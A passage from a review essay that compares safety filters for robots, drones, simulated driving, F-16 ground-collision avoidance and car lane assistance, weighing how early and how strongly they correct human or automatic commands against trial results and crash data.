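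In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) tested a switching filter on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which walked between random points in a room with up to two bins in the way. The filter estimated the safety of each velocity command using a camera, a laser scanner or both, and replaced the command entirely if the estimate fell below a threshold.

Without a filter, the robot collided in 49 per cent of the trials. With the six filters that Li tested, it collided in 18 to 30 per cent, and the filters were active for between 18.5 and 44.6 per cent of the steps. Filters that were active more often weren't reliably safer. The most active filter allowed collisions in 23 per cent of trials, while the safest was active for 29 per cent of the steps and allowed them in 18 per cent.

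Three of the filters predicted what the robot's sensors would show after the command and tested whether that next state was safe. With the camera alone, this reduced both the filter's activity and the collisions, but with the laser scanner alone it increased both. The prediction made the safety test better in the first case and worse in the second, and the filter was still not designed to limit its later corrections. A switching filter with a poor safety test can therefore be both intrusive and unsafe, and a better objective would not fix the test.

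Small corrections to the commands can also leave a machine far from where it was meant to go. Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, raise this objection to both the standard and the multi-step filters. Their loader weighs 23 tonnes and bends in the middle, and after avoiding an obstacle it has to bring both halves back to a set path. They simulate the trajectory the controller would have produced and penalise the distance of both halves from it. In simulation, the loader avoided every obstacle and stayed closer to the path than it did with existing filters.

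Roullier and colleagues minimise deviation in position, whereas most filters minimise deviation in command. For a loader with a reference path, position is clearly what matters. A person steering around a building site may have no fixed path, and a filter that kept pulling the machine back to a predicted path might be more intrusive than the avoidance itself.

### Controllers that don't mind being corrected

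Every filter here that added up later corrections either simulated the program issuing the commands or trained on the corrections that program would need. Tan and colleagues trained a separate copilot for each simulated pilot and leave open for later work whether a copilot transfers to people who behave differently. The reported savings are therefore close to what a filter can achieve with an excellent forecast. A poorer forecast would reduce them, but these experiments don't measure by how much.

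The controllers worked against the corrections in a limited sense, since the Crazyflie's kept steering towards a path beyond the boundary and the quadrotor's kept steering towards its goal through the spheres. But the corrections didn't change the rule either controller used to compute its commands. A controller of this kind is no worse off when a filter corrects 194 steps instead of 76, so the experiments can measure the number of extra corrections but not how much they matter.

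A controller can also learn from the filter's corrections. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), by the same researchers as the multi-step filter, put a safety filter around a drone's controller during reinforcement learning and subtracted a multiple of each squared correction from the controller's reward. The controller learned to give commands that needed less correcting, and it chattered less. On a real Crazyflie flying a figure of eight, it scored up to 20 per cent higher than a controller trained without the filter, but at most 1.5 per cent higher than one trained with a simple penalty for leaving the permitted area. Training the controller can therefore reduce the corrections a filter has to make, whichever objective the filter uses.

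## Experiments with people

Unlike an automatic controller, a person can dislike a correction and drive differently because of it.

### Two filters on the same race track

The racing trial compared two filters with each other. Oh and colleagues assigned 29 people to the last-moment filter, 29 to the barrier filter and 25 to no filter. Everyone drove three sessions in the simulator. The filters were active only in the second, so the first session recorded how people drove unaided and the third could show after-effects. Whenever the barrier filter intervened, a display showed the driver how much it was changing each control.

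Drivers with the barrier filter almost never left the track or hit another car. The table compares their second session with those of the other two groups. A difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Measure | Barrier filter compared with last-moment filter | Barrier filter compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per minute | Fewer, not significant | Significantly fewer |
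| Confidence in the system's robustness | Higher, not significant | Significantly higher |
| Rated sense of control | Significantly higher | Lower, not significant |
| Rated smoothness | Significantly higher | Lower, not significant |
| Measured jerk and changes in input | Significantly lower | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

Drivers felt more in control with the barrier filter even though it was active for about 50 per cent longer (30.3 against 19.7 per cent of the time). This suggests that duration alone is not an adequate measure of intrusion.

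The comparisons that found no significant difference are weaker evidence. With 29 people in each of two groups, a standard test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference only if it is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation. The trial could easily have missed a moderate difference in safety between the two filters, or a moderate loss of control relative to unassisted driving. Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter doesn't compromise agency, but the unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for control, and groups of this size can't show that the gap is zero.

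The barrier filter changed the drivers' commands less, with a published average of 0.184 against 0.305, but how much less depends on whether the averages include time steps without any correction. If they do, they can be compared directly. If they include only the corrected steps, each has to be multiplied by the share of time its filter was active, and the difference almost disappears.

| What the averages cover | Filter | Average size while active | Average size over all steps |
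|---|---|---|---|
| All time steps | Last-moment | 1.55 | 0.305 |
| All time steps | Barrier | 0.61 | 0.184 |
| Corrected steps only | Last-moment | 0.305 | 0.060 |
| Corrected steps only | Barrier | 0.184 | 0.056 |

The barrier filter's sum of sizes was 40 per cent lower on the first reading and 7 per cent lower on the second, which is close to a tie.

The first reading is more likely. Oh and colleagues plot the sizes of the corrections across all time steps, explicitly including those without an intervention, and the averages probably summarise the same data. Some doubt remains because they present the averages while discussing interventions.

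The sizes of the corrections also support the first reading. The last-moment filter replaces the driver's whole command. If it applies full braking while the throttle is fully open, the throttle and the brake each move through their full range, and the correction has a size of 2.8. Even if the driver has closed the throttle and is braking at half force, the correction is 1. An average of 1.55 while the filter is active is therefore much more plausible than 0.305, which would mean that drivers were usually doing almost exactly what the fallback was about to do.

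The choice of reading matters less for the sum of squares. If the corrections of both filters varied around their averages to the same relative degree, the barrier filter's sum of squares would be about 76 per cent lower on the first reading and 44 per cent lower on the second.

Drivers preferred the barrier filter, but the trial can't show how much of that preference came from its earlier intervention and how much from its staying closer to the driver's command.

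Another group could have settled this by driving with the barrier filter's γ set to zero, so that the filter waited until the last moment but still stayed close to the driver's command. If drivers had liked that filter as much as the one in the trial, the earlier start would have contributed little. A fourth group could have tested the opposite combination, with a filter that intervened earlier but took over completely.

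The barrier filter's head start of about a tenth of a second seems too small to explain the ratings by itself, so the difference in how the filters treated the command probably contributed too.

The barrier filter's success is a good reason to prefer adjustment to abrupt takeover. But neither filter gave any weight to later corrections, so the result doesn't show whether drivers would like a whole-trajectory filter even more.

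### Filters compared with no filter

Chaubey and colleagues had 66 people steer a simulated robot around the five rectangles of their maze. A joystick set the robot's acceleration, so the robot kept coasting after the person let go. Of the participants, 77 per cent rarely used a joystick. Participants had to reach a series of goals as quickly as possible, and a goal counted only if the robot was fully inside it and moving slowly. After a collision, the robot went back to the start or to the last goal.

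Everyone completed the course once with the filter and once without it, with two minutes of free practice before each run. One group started with the filter and the other started without it.

Nobody collided while the filter was on. People also finished sooner with it, even though the researchers excluded time lost to collisions from the unassisted times. Participants rated the task as less demanding and less frustrating with the filter, and they felt safer. The differences were significant for every question, though the result was weakest for time pressure.

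The rating of control is the most surprising result. Participants scored the statement "The agent accurately followed my actions" higher with the filter than without it, even though the robot followed every command exactly without the filter. They were probably judging whether the robot went where they meant it to go. If so, a correction that prevents an unintended collision can make a person feel more in control.

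In the racing trial, by contrast, the unassisted drivers gave the highest ratings, although the difference from the barrier group wasn't significant. The questions may partly explain the contrast, since Oh and colleagues also asked whether the vehicle had at times done something the driver didn't want. A beginner with an unfamiliar joystick may also gain more from correction than someone steering a car.

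Broad and colleagues gave their 20 participants no goal beyond trying to keep a simulated race car on the road and a two-wheeled balancing robot upright. Participants could otherwise drive however they liked. Each person made ten runs with the filter and ten without it on each machine, and the researchers varied which came first. A run ended at the first failure, or after 20 seconds for the robot and 30 for the car.

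The filter significantly increased the share of runs without a failure and the time before a failure. In the questionnaire, participants strongly preferred driving with the filter and reported little frustration.

Broad and colleagues also measured how far each human command was from the nearest safe command, in both assisted and unassisted runs. The measurements therefore show how much correction people needed even when they received none.

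| Machine | Filter | Average distance from the nearest safe command | Share of sampled commands that were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing robot | Off | 0.46 | 28% |
| Balancing robot | On | 0.21 | 50% |
| Race car | Off | 0.05 | 38% |
| Race car | On | 0.07 | 35% |

With the balancing robot, the filter more than halved the correction people needed. A robot has many more safe commands when it is nearly upright than when it is already falling, so each correction made the next one smaller. This was a side effect, since the filter minimised only the present correction.

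No such benefit appeared with the race car. If anything, people needed slightly more correction with the filter on, though the figures varied so much between people that this may be noise. Broad and colleagues suggest that the filter had less to do because people had experience with cars.

Neither experiment can show which kind of filter intrudes less, because both compared a filter with no filter, and an unassisted person receives no corrections. In such a comparison, participants weigh the annoyance of being corrected against the crashes the filter prevented. Suppose a person values the avoided crashes at 10 points, and a late filter annoys them by 4 points and an early one by 2. They would prefer either filter to none, so people in a trial of either one would say they liked it. The benefit was large in these two experiments, since a crash ended the run or sent the robot back.

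The comparisons show that people can like a stepwise filter. The maze filter let people go up to the edge of its safe set, and they still rated it well on control and frustration. However, its corrections moved a dot on a screen, and the same change in acceleration might feel quite different to someone sitting in a machine.

None of the three trials used a filter that minimises cumulative correction. A direct test would give drivers two adjusting filters with the same safe set, one that minimises only the current correction and one that also takes into account later corrections, predicted from a forecast of the driver's commands.

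### Steering guidance inside and outside a band

Research on steering assistance makes a different comparison, between a gentle push that is always present and one that comes only near a limit. In haptic steering guidance, a motor applies a torque to the steering wheel, which the driver can feel and either give way to or resist.

Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, call this direct shared control. In indirect shared control, a program mixes the driver's input with the automation's before anything reaches the wheels. A common formula is

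u = λu_human + (1 − λ)u_auto

where λ is the driver's share of the authority. The safety filters in the three trials are closer to the indirect kind, because they determine the final input and the person can't overrule them. A driver who dislikes haptic guidance can simply push back. The steering studies therefore test how people respond to advice they can feel, which may be easier to accept than an enforced correction.

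Their review also cites experiments in which continuous haptic feedback worked better than switching between manual and automatic control. This comparison has the same weakness as the one in the racing trial, since switching differs from continuous guidance in more than its timing. A fairer comparison would be with a band, where the guidance stays off while the car is near the centre of the lane and applies a limited torque when the car is about to stray too far.

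An earlier simulator experiment by Delft researchers tested two such bands and two kinds of continuous guidance. Its 32 participants drove at a fixed 100 kilometres per hour along a 12-kilometre road. The plain band applied torque only when the system predicted that the car would be more than half a metre from the lane centre one second later. The returning band started at the same threshold but continued until the predicted error fell below 10 centimetres. The researchers also switched off the guidance without warning just before a curve near the end of each drive.

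| Measure | No guidance | Plain band | Returning band | Continuous | Continuous, double strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre (cm) | 23 | 21 | 19 | 16 | 14 |
| Largest distance from lane centre (cm) | 77 | 60 | 55 | 59 | 55 |
| Torque applied by the driver (Nm) | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Satisfaction (−2 to 2) | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Largest distance in the curve after the shutdown (cm) | 46 | 46 | 48 | 56 | 68 |

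All four systems prevented large errors about equally well, which is the closest result here to a measure of safety. Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the centre, but drifting 20 centimetres from the centre of a wide lane isn't dangerous, so a safety filter wouldn't need to correct it.

Drivers nevertheless liked normal continuous guidance significantly better than the plain band. Some said the band's on-off behaviour was annoying and hard to interpret, which sounds much like chattering. The returning band, a remedy for this behaviour, had a higher average satisfaction score than the plain band, but the difference was not significant. The late start may have bothered people less than the repeated switching.

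When the guidance was twice as strong, drivers' average satisfaction score fell by about half. Some drivers almost let go of the wheel, while others steered against the motor. Drivers can differ in whether they find the same torque helpful or intrusive.

Because the car's speed was fixed, that experiment couldn't show whether people use the help to drive faster. *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (Melman, de Winter and Abbink, 2017) let 24 people choose their own speed. Each drove a 1.8-metre-wide car along a 2.2-metre-wide lane between cones, for 13.9 kilometres in each of four conditions. The researchers explained every system beforehand, let participants practise with it, and told them to drive normally while hitting as few cones as possible. A red dot on the screen marked each hit.

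The band in this experiment switched on when the system predicted an error of more than 20 centimetres, which was all the room the car had on either side in its lane, so it acted close to the last moment. One version of the continuous guidance also faded out as the car accelerated from 125 to 130 kilometres per hour.

| Measure | No guidance | Band | Continuous | Continuous, fading at high speed |
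|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (km/h) | 105.7 | 108.3 | 113.3 | 106.4 |
| Time above 125 km/h | 9.8% | 13.4% | 23.8% | 5.3% |
| Time outside the lane | 7.2% | 3.9% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Average guidance torque (Nm) | – | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Rated workload (0 to 100) | 47.8 | 42.2 | 32.8 | 33.3 |
| Satisfaction (−2 to 2) | – | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The band achieved 86 per cent of the continuous system's reduction in time outside the lane, with an average torque less than a third as large. Most drivers steer back towards the centre without help, but continuous guidance pushes them anyway. In the wall example, the sum of sizes gave the same ranking once some drivers braked without help.

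The ranking reverses for workload. Continuous guidance, which corrected drivers the most, significantly reduced their workload compared with unassisted driving, while the band did not. A designer who measured only torque would have counted this help as intrusion.

Satisfaction scores were higher for the continuous systems, but the differences between the three systems weren't significant. This band also had the returning feature, which fits the suspicion that repeated switching caused much of the earlier dislike. Across the two experiments, continuous guidance was modestly more comfortable, while the band intervened much less.

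Neither system is a whole-trajectory filter. Continuous guidance follows a path its designers chose and is not designed to reduce later corrections. It also intervenes when steering is safe, whereas a whole-trajectory filter would not if it predicted no later trouble. The experiments provide evidence about early, gentle action in general. A filter that acted early only when it predicted a large correction might combine some advantages of both systems.

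### Faster driving, bolder routes and reliance

Participants in the cone experiment drove about 7 kilometres per hour faster with continuous guidance than without guidance. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so this increase lengthens it by about 15 per cent. The guidance reduced steering errors, but the higher speed gave drivers less time to deal with anything else.

Melman and colleagues call this behavioural adaptation. One explanation is that drivers balance speed against risk or difficulty, so when a system makes the task easier, they use some of that benefit to drive faster. Melman and colleagues cite a study in which drivers of taxis with anti-lock brakes left smaller gaps to the car in front than drivers of taxis without them. People may also adapt more to systems they can feel working. That would be a disadvantage for filters that correct early and often, compared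 with emergency systems that a driver may never experience.

The evidence that a band avoids the problem is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Average speed with the band was between the speeds for unassisted driving and continuous guidance, and not significantly different from either. Only the fading version led to significantly slower driving than ordinary continuous guidance.

Fading guidance out as speed rises is a clever remedy, because a driver who speeds loses the help that made speeding comfortable. The same remedy can't be used for a safety filter, because withdrawing the filter at high speed would leave the driver unprotected when a mistake would do the most harm.

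Late filters change behaviour as well. One participant in the maze experiment of Chaubey and colleagues wrote that with assistance "I tend to choose more aggressive (and shorter) route", and that without it they moved slowly and stayed ready to stop. This helps explain the faster completion times. A bolder route is better in a simulation with a reliable filter, but on a real road, where the filter's model may be wrong, the driver would be giving up a safety margin that the filter might not be able to replace.

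Some participants in Broad and colleagues' experiment deliberately tried to make the filter fail. They drove along the edge of the safe region, whereas they were much more careful without the filter. The researchers hadn't explained how the assistance worked, which may have encouraged this. Such testing makes the recorded corrections larger, so a filter that people trust enough to test can look more intrusive in the data than one they avoid triggering.

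Drivers would have to adapt a lot to cancel the advantage of early braking in the wall example. The smallest possible sum of squared corrections grows with the cube of the speed. If early correction led the driver to approach 7 per cent faster, the minimum would rise from 8.9 to about 11, still far below the last-moment filter's 50 at the original speed. This sum doesn't include the effect of reaching every other hazard 7 per cent faster.

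Reliance is a separate problem that appears when the assistance stops. In the fixed-speed steering experiment, drivers who had used double-strength continuous guidance reached an average maximum distance of 68 centimetres from the lane centre in the curve after the shutdown, compared with 46 centimetres for those who had driven without guidance. Neither of the two bands had this after-effect. Drivers using the plain band had been beyond the half-metre threshold less than 3 per cent of the time, so they had steered for themselves almost throughout.

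The after-effect was brief, and drivers recovered within the curve. They also noticed the loss of continuous guidance, whereas most people with a band couldn't tell that theirs had gone. Not noticing has a drawback as well as a benefit, because a driver who is unaware that a last-moment filter has failed will keep driving normally and won't be protected when the filter is needed.

Chaubey and colleagues found a different kind of reliance. People who had completed the maze with the filter first were slower when they later drove without it than people who began unassisted, although their practice on the same course should have made them faster. They may have learned routes that worked only with the filter, or never learned how early the robot had to slow down. They may instead have become more cautious once they knew the protection was gone, which would not be a bad result. The experiment doesn't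 distinguish between these explanations.

The lap times in the third racing session also hint at reliance on the filter, but Oh and colleagues found no significant difference. Drivers had used the filter for only one session by then. The steering experiments also lasted only seven or eight minutes per system, while people who drive with a filter every day have much more time to forget what it does for them.

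## Flight tests and systems in everyday use

F-16 pilots have flown with a last-moment filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since autumn 2014, whereas the drivers in the simulator experiments used each system for minutes. Auto GCAS, which recovered the unconscious student over Arizona, is meant to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 deaths, and the system can prevent an estimated 98 per cent of them.

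### A filter that waits on purpose

The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, written by a group developing open-source versions for other aircraft, lists the designers' three priorities in order. The first is "do no harm", which means that the system must not make flying more dangerous. For example, it switches itself off if it can't verify the aircraft's attitude, because a recovery based on a false attitude could steer the jet into the ground. The second is "do not interfere", which means that the system must stay inactive unless a collision is imminent. "Avoid ground collisions" comes third, so the system does nothing when it can't establish that the danger is real or that a recovery would help.

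The program predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of ground heights. If a collision is highly likely, an autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up. Fighters need only this one manoeuvre because they climb well. Slower aircraft climb poorly but turn tightly, so a version for them also has to consider climbing turns to the left and right. A filter with more manoeuvres can leave the pilot alone for longer, because it doesn't have to step in while any one of them would still work.

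The height at which a recovery must begin varies widely with the dive angle. A jet that flies at a constant 300 metres per second and pulls up at five times the force of gravity loses about 1,080 metres (3,500 feet) levelling out from a 60-degree dive. It loses another 260 metres for each second it first spends rolling upright. From a 10-degree dive, the pull-up takes only about 35 metres. A filter that acted at a fixed height of 4,000 feet would leave little margin in the steep dive and would interrupt every low-level flight.

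An activation can therefore be late even when it happens high above the ground. In two cases over a Nevada training range, Auto GCAS took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground after the pilots had passed out. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft, the Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science.

Pilots call an unnecessary recovery a "nuisance fly-up". The FAA VAIL Project gives two reasons to avoid them, even if that reduces protection. Pilots turn off a system that keeps interfering, which leaves them with no protection from it. An unexpected pull-up can also distract or disorient a pilot who was flying safely.

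Fighter pilots often point their aircraft at the ground deliberately. The system's first save came during a steep strafing attack, and the laboratory's programme manager told Air Force Magazine that it activated "at the very last possible second". A filter that began easing the aircraft out of such dives several seconds earlier would also have interfered with all the attacks that pilots were about to break off themselves. Like the attentive drivers in the wall example, pilots almost always pull out unaided, so waiting is better unless there are signs that a particular pilot is in trouble.

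Waiting also makes it easier to tell whether a correction was necessary. If the prediction is accurate and the pilot hasn't acted by the last moment when recovery is possible, the aircraft would have crashed without the correction. If the system had stepped in ten seconds earlier, that would be less clear, because the pilot might still have acted. The prediction isn't perfect, and a conscious pilot might sometimes have recovered even at the last moment, but when the pilot is unconscious there is little doubt that the correction was necessary.

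The laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer, gives 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in *Auto GCAS*, a page that is also undated. More recent press coverage, EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'*, adds three F-22s. The FAA VAIL Project notes that no F-16 pilot flew a sound aircraft into the ground in more than eight years after the installation.

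These are impressive results for a filter with such a low priority on avoiding collisions. But none of the counts comes with the number of nuisance fly-ups or pilot overrides. The counts show that a filter that acts late can save lives, but not how often it takes control from a pilot who was already handling the situation.

### Blending the pilot's command with a recovery

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe Guardrails, a filter that takes control gradually. They tested it with the US Air Force Test Pilot School in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that can run experimental control programs. Over five flights and fourteen scenarios, pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force while the filter held them back.

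Guardrails relies on a backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. At each moment it simulates this turn from the aircraft's present state and finds h, the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have on the way. (The aircraft must also be able to complete the turn within the time simulated.) The command that reaches the aircraft is

u = (1 − λ)u_human + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

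At the edge of the safe set, where h is zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. Far inside the set, λ is close to 0 and the pilot's command passes almost unchanged. The designers choose β, which sets how quickly control shifts. When h is 1/β, λ is 0.37; it falls to 0.14 at 2/β and 0.05 at 3/β.

Suppose λ is 0.37, the pilot commands 0.5 g to push the nose down, and the backup command is 1 g, to stay level. The aircraft then receives a command of 0.69 g. The correction is λ times the difference between the two commands, regardless of whether the pilot's command was safe. A barrier filter that solves for the nearest permitted input would leave a safe command unchanged, while blending shifts it slightly and may change an unsafe one more than necessary.

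Singletary and colleagues call their filter "minimally invasive", meaning that the aircraft handles normally away from the limits. The filter minimises neither the present correction nor the total. They chose blending because it needs no optimisation in flight, and because the usual barrier filter would have to calculate how h changes with each of the eight state variables in their aircraft model, which takes a lot of computation.

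In the altitude test, the pilot started just below 21,000 feet and tried to fly through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then a floor at 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed within both limits. The factor λ remained below 1, so the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot turned away from a limit, λ fell quickly.

In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at a vertical boundary in the air. About 25 seconds into the test, the filter's commands began to differ strongly from the pilot's, and the aircraft banked until it was flying parallel to the boundary. For roughly the next 25 seconds, the pilot commanded hard rolls towards the forbidden side, but with λ close to 1, these commands had almost no effect on the aircraft. A filter that takes over gradually can therefore end up with nearly complete control, and keep it for as long as the pilot tries to steer towards the boundary.

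Later tests combined the limits. In one, the filter banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to keep it out of the closed airspace, gave control back when the pilot turned away, and intervened again half a minute later when the pilot turned hard towards the boundary while descending to the floor. The pilot then pulled up sharply. The filter allowed the climb but limited the load it commanded to 4 g. In some tests, the measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the real aircraft overshot its commands, which the simplified model didn't predict.

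The aircraft flew along its limits for long periods, though not always smoothly. When the pilot kept pushing down at the floor, the aircraft bounced gently for about 50 seconds. As it neared the floor, λ rose and the backup pushed it up. As the margin grew, λ fell and the pilot's command brought it down again. This is a slow, mild form of chattering, so blending reduces the alternation between two commands but does not necessarily end it. Singletary and colleagues accepted the bouncing because making λ rise more steeply near the limit would have taken more control from the pilot there.

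They also found that Guardrails became active relatively far from the floor, which they list as a limitation. They plot the commands and report the times at which the filter intervened, measured from the start of each test, but they don't give the total or peak correction or the distance at which blending began. The tests therefore don't allow the kind of comparison that the drone experiments did.

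There are no pilot ratings either. Pilots' comments on how the backup manoeuvre felt helped with tuning, but nobody asked them to compare blending with a sudden takeover. The pilots also knew where each limit was and had been told to try to cross it. A pilot who has forgotten about a geofence might take the gradual bank as a useful warning, or might mistake it for a control fault and fight it.

Auto GCAS and Guardrails also guard against different things. Pilots have good reasons to fly close to the ground, and the last-moment design leaves them free to do so. They usually have less reason to fly up to a geofence or an artificial floor high in the air, so acting early interferes less with their flying. Neither record shows which design pilots would prefer at the same limit.

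### Lane assistance that drivers can switch off

Many cars have two kinds of steering assistance. Lane departure prevention acts when the car approaches a lane line, either steering it back or braking the wheels on one side. Lane centring steers all the time to keep the car near the middle of the lane. Neither is a whole-trajectory filter, nor was the steering guidance in the simulator trials, and the driver can overrule both systems. Drivers can also switch them off, so whether they leave them on gives some evidence of how they feel about them after months of use.

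*Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports the settings found in 2,384 cars that owners had brought to ten dealerships around Washington, DC. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. All the systems kept their last setting when the driver restarted the car. Lane departure systems were on in 87 per cent of the cars, compared with 51 per cent in a similar study from 2016.

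Part of the increase comes from which cars were sampled. About a third were Mazdas and another third Volvos, both makes with high use. Most cars in the 2016 sample also had systems that only gave a warning, while 99 per cent of those in the newer study had systems that could steer or brake as well. But use rose or stayed high for each of the four makes that appeared in both studies.

The 87 per cent includes drivers who kept the warning but turned the steering function off. The steering function was on in 76 per cent of the cars that had it, from 97 per cent of Mazdas to 35 per cent of Fords. Another 42 per cent of Fords had only the warning on. Their drivers may have wanted to be warned of a drift without having the car correct it, or they may never have changed the default setting.

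Another reason settings are an imperfect measure of approval is that some drivers probably leave a system on because turning it off is a bother. Systems that drivers could switch off only through a menu were 15 per cent more likely to be on than those with a button. Inconvenience can't be the whole explanation, though, since 99 per cent of Mazdas with a simple button also had the system on.

Lane systems annoy drivers partly because they act so often. Collision warnings seldom sound in normal driving, but cars frequently touch or cross lane lines. Lane departure systems use the turn signal, the driver's advance notice of a lane change, to distinguish a deliberate change from a drift. Many drivers don't signal. The system then treats the lane change as a drift, and if it acts near the line, it corrects a move the driver intended.

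### Whether earlier steering wins drivers over

A comparison of four cars on a divided road suggests that drivers prefer earlier corrections. IIHS's *Challenge accepted* (2018) reports that a test driver made each car drift towards the lines 40 times on curves and 40 times on straight stretches, at 50 miles per hour. The Chevrolet Malibu and Volvo S90 began steering while further inside the lane than the Ford Fusion and Honda Accord, and they turned less sharply. Chevrolet and Volvo drivers also left the system on more often than Ford and Honda drivers.

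The systems that acted earlier also worked much better. The Volvo never crossed a solid line by more than 35 centimetres, and the Chevrolet avoided doing so in 80 per cent of the trials, compared with less than 20 per cent for the other two cars. Drivers may have valued a system that kept them in the lane, regardless of when it acted. The menu may again have mattered too, since an earlier IIHS study found the system on in 86 per cent of Volvo XC90s, where switching it off took several steps. With only four cars, which differed in all these ways, the comparison is weak evidence for acting early, though it does count against acting so late that the system fails.

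A system that acts only near the lane lines could also bounce a car from one side of the lane to the other, as the VISTA bounced at its floor. Recordings of ordinary driving give little sign that this is common. Ali, Terranova and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Lane Keeping and Departure Scenarios Using Large-Scale Naturalistic Driving Data*, found that lane keeping assistance consistently reduced variation in the car's side-to-side position without changing its average position. Widespread bouncing would have increased the variation, though an average across many cars could hide a few models that bounce.

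Lane centring isn't always smooth either. When 20 IIHS employees drove five cars with the feature, they complained of abrupt, jerky steering, and some found the corrections pointless or counterproductive, according to the trade publication Gardner Web. Fewer than half said the cars consistently detected the lane markings. These were older cars, but the complaint applies to any system that steers continuously, because every camera error affects the steering.

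Cox and colleagues didn't measure how often drivers switch lane centring off, and such a figure would be hard to compare. Drivers typically turn lane centring on for a stretch of motorway, so finding it off in a garage isn't evidence that they dislike it.

### Crashes with and without lane centring

The largest recent study of crashes, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government. It covers 98 million vehicles and police reports from 16 states. It compares how often cars with and without each driver-assistance feature left the road in a single-vehicle crash. To account for how much people drive, the analysts divided the number of these crashes by the number of times another vehicle hit a car in the same group from behind.

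| Equipment | Reduction in all road-departure crashes | Reduction in those with moderate or worse injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) |
| Warning and lane departure prevention | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) |
| Both of these and lane centring | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) |

(The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals.)

Steering assistance reduced crashes, but adding lane centring made no clear difference, since the intervals in the last two rows overlap almost entirely. Only the cars with all three features had a significant reduction in fatal and serious crashes. That reduction was 12 per cent, but its interval of 0.9 to 21.2 per cent is too wide to show that lane centring was responsible.

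PARTS recorded which systems each car had when it left the factory. Nobody knows which systems were on at the time of a crash, or whether a driver was using lane centring. If half the drivers had switched departure prevention off, a measured reduction of 5.3 per cent would mean a reduction of about 10.6 per cent for those who used it. If 76 per cent had used it, the rate Cox and colleagues found for the steering function, the reduction for those drivers would be about 7 per cent. Both figures assume that people who switch the system off otherwise drive like those who don't.

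The rear impacts may be a poor comparison for crashes in which a car leaves the road. Those crashes tend to happen in rural areas with high speed limits, while rear impacts are more common elsewhere. If people who buy well-equipped cars drive more in cities, their cars will leave the road less often even with the systems off. The benefit was also notably smaller in fleet vehicles, and the study doesn't establish why.

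A newer study of General Motors cars found a larger effect than the PARTS data showed. Cars with lane keeping assistance were 14 per cent less likely to be in the injury crashes it is designed to prevent, according to CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026). The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the PARTS data cover nine manufacturers, whose systems vary more than those of one.

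Automatic emergency braking, which acts when a collision is imminent, did far better in both studies. PARTS found 49 per cent fewer crashes into the vehicle in front, and the General Motors study found 57 per cent fewer injury crashes. These results show that a late correction can be effective in everyday driving. But braking for a car ahead and steering back into a lane are different tasks, so the gap between these figures and those for lane systems does not measure the value of acting late.

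Comparing crash rates between cars with and without a feature can mislead. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found that Nissan Rogues with both lane centring and departure prevention had 44 per cent fewer lane departure crashes than Rogues with neither. But the package's apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for lane centring. Below 37 miles per hour, it works only when the car is following another vehicle. Something else about these cars or their buyers probably explains much of the difference. Carmakers also sell many features in bundles, as IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes for Mazda, so even a real reduction can be hard to attribute to one feature.

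### Drivers who stop steering

Continuous assistance may also change how ready people are to take over. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used lane centring with automatic speed control. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver steers within the lane, but General Motors' and Tesla's stop centring the car, and Tesla drivers then have to turn the system back on.

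The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do. In one, a pickup towing a trailer weaved in and out of the next lane. Owners whose systems share the steering were 48 per cent less likely than the other owners to expect to pass it hands-free, and 29 per cent more likely to say they would steer to one side. When the pickup drove steadily but close to the line, the figures were 40 and 26 per cent.

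Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that people become reluctant to steer when they have to keep reactivating the system afterward. Most owners believed their system shared the steering even when it didn't, so the difference seems to come more from habit than from understanding. Hands-free driving probably doesn't explain it, because each group included one system that allows it and one that doesn't. But the study relied on answers about videos, and the owners had chosen their own cars, so Tesla buyers may simply drive differently from Nissan buyers.

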